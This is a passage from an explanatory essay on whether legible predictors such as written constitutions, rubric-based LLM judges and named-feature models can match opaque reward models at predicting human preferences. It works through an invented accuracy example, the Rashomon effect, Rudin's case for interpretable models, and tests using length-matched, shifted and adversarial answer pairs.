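Revel and colleagues tested only opaque models, but the same methods would work on a legible predictor. Suppose the opaque predictor has a much larger imprint for eloquence, and its lead comes entirely from pairs in which people chose the more eloquent answer. Eloquence would then probably explain the gap. If the lead were just as large when people chose the less eloquent answer, something else would have to explain it.

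### A worked example

In this invented example, an LLM judge and a majority vote use the same list of principles. Researchers test both of them and an opaque reward model on random pairs of answers, then test two of the three on other pairs whose answers are almost equally long.

| Predictor | Random pairs | Length-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque reward model | 72% | 67% |
| LLM judge with principles | 68% | 66% |
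| Majority vote on the principles | 64% | Not tested |

The judge scores 68% on the random pairs, and the majority vote scores 64%. Since both have the same principles, the judge must be combining them better, applying them better or adding opinions of its own. The researchers can narrow this down by running the judge without the principles. If it still scores 68%, the principles haven't added to its accuracy, and the majority vote's 64% is a better guide to what they can predict.

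The reward model's lead over the judge is also four points on the random pairs, so the judge's recovered share is 18/22, or 82%. Both predictors do worse on the length-matched pairs. That alone doesn't show that either uses length, because those pairs may be harder to judge. But the reward model loses five points and the judge only two, so the gap shrinks to one point and the recovered share rises to 16/17, or 94%.

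About three of the reward model's four extra points therefore seem to depend on length. A developer who considers length a bad reason shouldn't try to recover them. The remaining point could come from a missing principle or from chance. Matching answers by length probably also makes them more similar in thoroughness, so the reward model may have lost a cue the developer would endorse.

A real study would need many pairs to support these conclusions. If only one of the reward model and the judge is right on 20% of pairs, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is 1.4 points on a set of 1,000 pairs. The standard error of the change between two such gaps is 2.0 points, so a three-point change could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 3,500 pairs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

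### Equal accuracy and legible wins

If the two predictors are equally accurate, the written reasons may be right, information may have leaked into the legible predictor, or both predictors may be relying on the same surface cue. Researchers can check for leakage with the tests described for concept bottlenecks.

Length could influence both predictors. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality traits that preference data encourages, gives each trait a positive score when people's choices favour it. More verbose answers scored 0.34 on MultiPref, 0.26 on PRISM and 0.16 on general data from Chatbot Arena, while more concise answers scored negatively on all three. A reward model could learn to prefer longer answers from any of these datasets, and a language model applying the rule "select the more informative response" might choose the same answers.

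Researchers should also check whether the two predictors make the same choices. If both are 70% accurate, they could agree on every pair or on as few as 40%, depending on how much their errors overlap. If they rarely make the same errors, the written principles can't describe what the opaque model learned well, despite the equal accuracy.

When the legible predictor wins, it is usually because data is scarce. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. The model had to learn each person's preferences from that person's own choices. The embedding described each option with 4,096 numbers, far too many to weight reliably from so few choices. Restricting the model to ten named dimensions made it more accurate on held-out choices.

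Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried random projections, because using fewer numbers would simplify the task even if the dimensions meant nothing. The named dimensions did significantly better than the random ones. This is stronger evidence that named concepts help than SparseRM provides, although these experiments concerned dilemmas and films, not chatbot answers.

The named dimensions also let participants correct the model. After each choice, participants saw what the model had inferred, such as that they like highly emotional films, and could remove or change it. These corrections could raise accuracy further. They gave the model information that wasn't in the choices, which there is no simple way to collect with an opaque model.

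This kind of advantage for written reasons should shrink as the opaque predictor gets more data, as the benefit of named contrasts did in the Moral Machine study.

### The Rashomon effect

Even a constitution that predicts well may not give people's real reasons, because a very different one may predict equally well. Findeis and colleagues connect this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well (*Statistical Modeling*, 2001).

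The number of possible constitutions makes this likely. Clifford and colleagues' version of the original method reduced 400 candidate principles to 100 before selecting from them. There are about 75 million ways to choose five principles from 100. Even if only one in a million of these lists came within a point of the best accuracy, there would be about 75 of them.

A larger test can separate constitutions whose true accuracies differ slightly, but some ties would remain with any amount of data. If the more thorough answer is also the longer one in every pair in a dataset, the principles "select the more thorough response" and "select the longer response" will always choose the same answer. Accuracy on that dataset then can't show which principle people follow.

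Findeis and colleagues therefore warn that someone could pick whichever of several equally good constitutions makes a demographic group look worst, then present it as the explanation for that group's choices. They also warn that if a constitution lacks a harmful principle, that isn't evidence that the data is free of the corresponding bias, because another constitution might include the principle.

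A harmful principle that predicts well deserves attention even if no annotator followed it, because a reward model trained on the same choices could learn it, and it would be hard to find in the model's weights. Opaque models also have a Rashomon effect, since two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different cues. Findeis and colleagues point out that differences between two constitutions are at least easier to see.

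### Whether legibility has to cost accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, used the Rashomon effect to argue for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). If a great many models predict about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to understand. Rudin therefore rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate.

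Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, makes such predictions for some American courts. A model of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Florida. Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model after the fact. An explanation that always matched the model would be just as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong.

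The argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, as Rudin notes. The Moral Machine data fits that description well because it consists of coded facts about each dilemma.

Chatbot answers don't come with such a list, so someone has to convert the text into features first, usually with an opaque language model. Most of the AUC that Movva and colleagues lost was lost in this step. Using a more capable language model to score the features may improve accuracy, but more of the judgement then happens inside that model, where nobody can read it.

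Some good reasons are also easy to state but hard to apply. "Select the response with the valid proof" is a short principle, but an executor needs to understand the mathematics to use it. Even if many accurate neural networks exist for this task, there may be no set of simple rules that anyone could apply by hand. The Rashomon argument makes a readable model plausible but doesn't guarantee one, and finding it may be impractical even if it exists.

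These objections don't establish that making a predictor legible must greatly reduce its accuracy on text. The opaque models that scored three to eight points higher in the table had different base models or training data from the legible ones. A well-matched comparison could show a smaller loss, and some of that loss could come from no longer using cues that the developer doesn't want.

### Tests with shifted and adversarial pairs

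A random split does a poor job of distinguishing good reasons from surface cues because the training and test pairs come from the same source. If longer answers usually win in the training pairs, they will usually win in the test pairs too. A predictor that has learned to prefer length will then score about as well as one that has learned to prefer thoroughness.

Shifted pairs come from a source where the cue, such as length, and the good reason, such as thoroughness, are related differently than in ordinary pairs. In adversarial pairs, the two favour different answers, for example because the longer answer is less thorough. If length and thoroughness favour the same answer in 80% of ordinary pairs, only about 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary pairs can show which one a predictor follows, while every adversarial pair can.

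The selection experiment by Go and colleagues is the best-matched comparison of this kind. Each predictor picks out answers that exploit its mistakes, which in effect creates its own adversarial test. On the Reddit data, the feature regression held up much better than the fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL.

They also used an established reward model, trained on much more data, to select the answers. The feature regressions' scores stayed closer to that model's scores than the standard preference model's did. Both tests suggest that the readable features generalise better, but both used another neural network as the reference, not a person.

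Researchers have compared two rubric systems with scalar models on pairs chosen to mislead judges. SVR beat Skywork-Reward-V2 on RubricBench but lost to it on general benchmarks. OpenRS beat the scalar model it was tested against on RM-Bench but was worse at predicting ordinary users' votes. One would expect this pattern if scalar models rely on surface cues that help them predict everyday approval.

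However, Skywork scored slightly higher than SVR on RM-Bench, so scalar models don't always give a polished but worse answer the higher score. The training data also differed in both comparisons. And because RM-Bench rewards correctness, a predictor can score higher on it by finding errors better, without predicting any better what people approve of.

Researchers can also look for useful shifts between existing datasets. In the *Feedback Forensics* data, all three datasets favour verbose answers, so training on one and testing on another might not reveal that a predictor relies on length. Bold and italic text is a more promising test because its score falls from 0.17 on MultiPref to 0.01 on PRISM. A predictor that learned from MultiPref to reward bold text should lose some of its advantage on PRISM.

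Such a loss could have other causes, since the two datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and chatbots. Researchers can avoid this problem by padding one answer without adding content, then showing the original pair to some people and the edited pair to others from the same population. If the reward model switches to the padded answer but people's choices stay the same, the model was relying on length. If people switch too, length is part of what they approve of, and a constitution that omits it will predict their choices less well.
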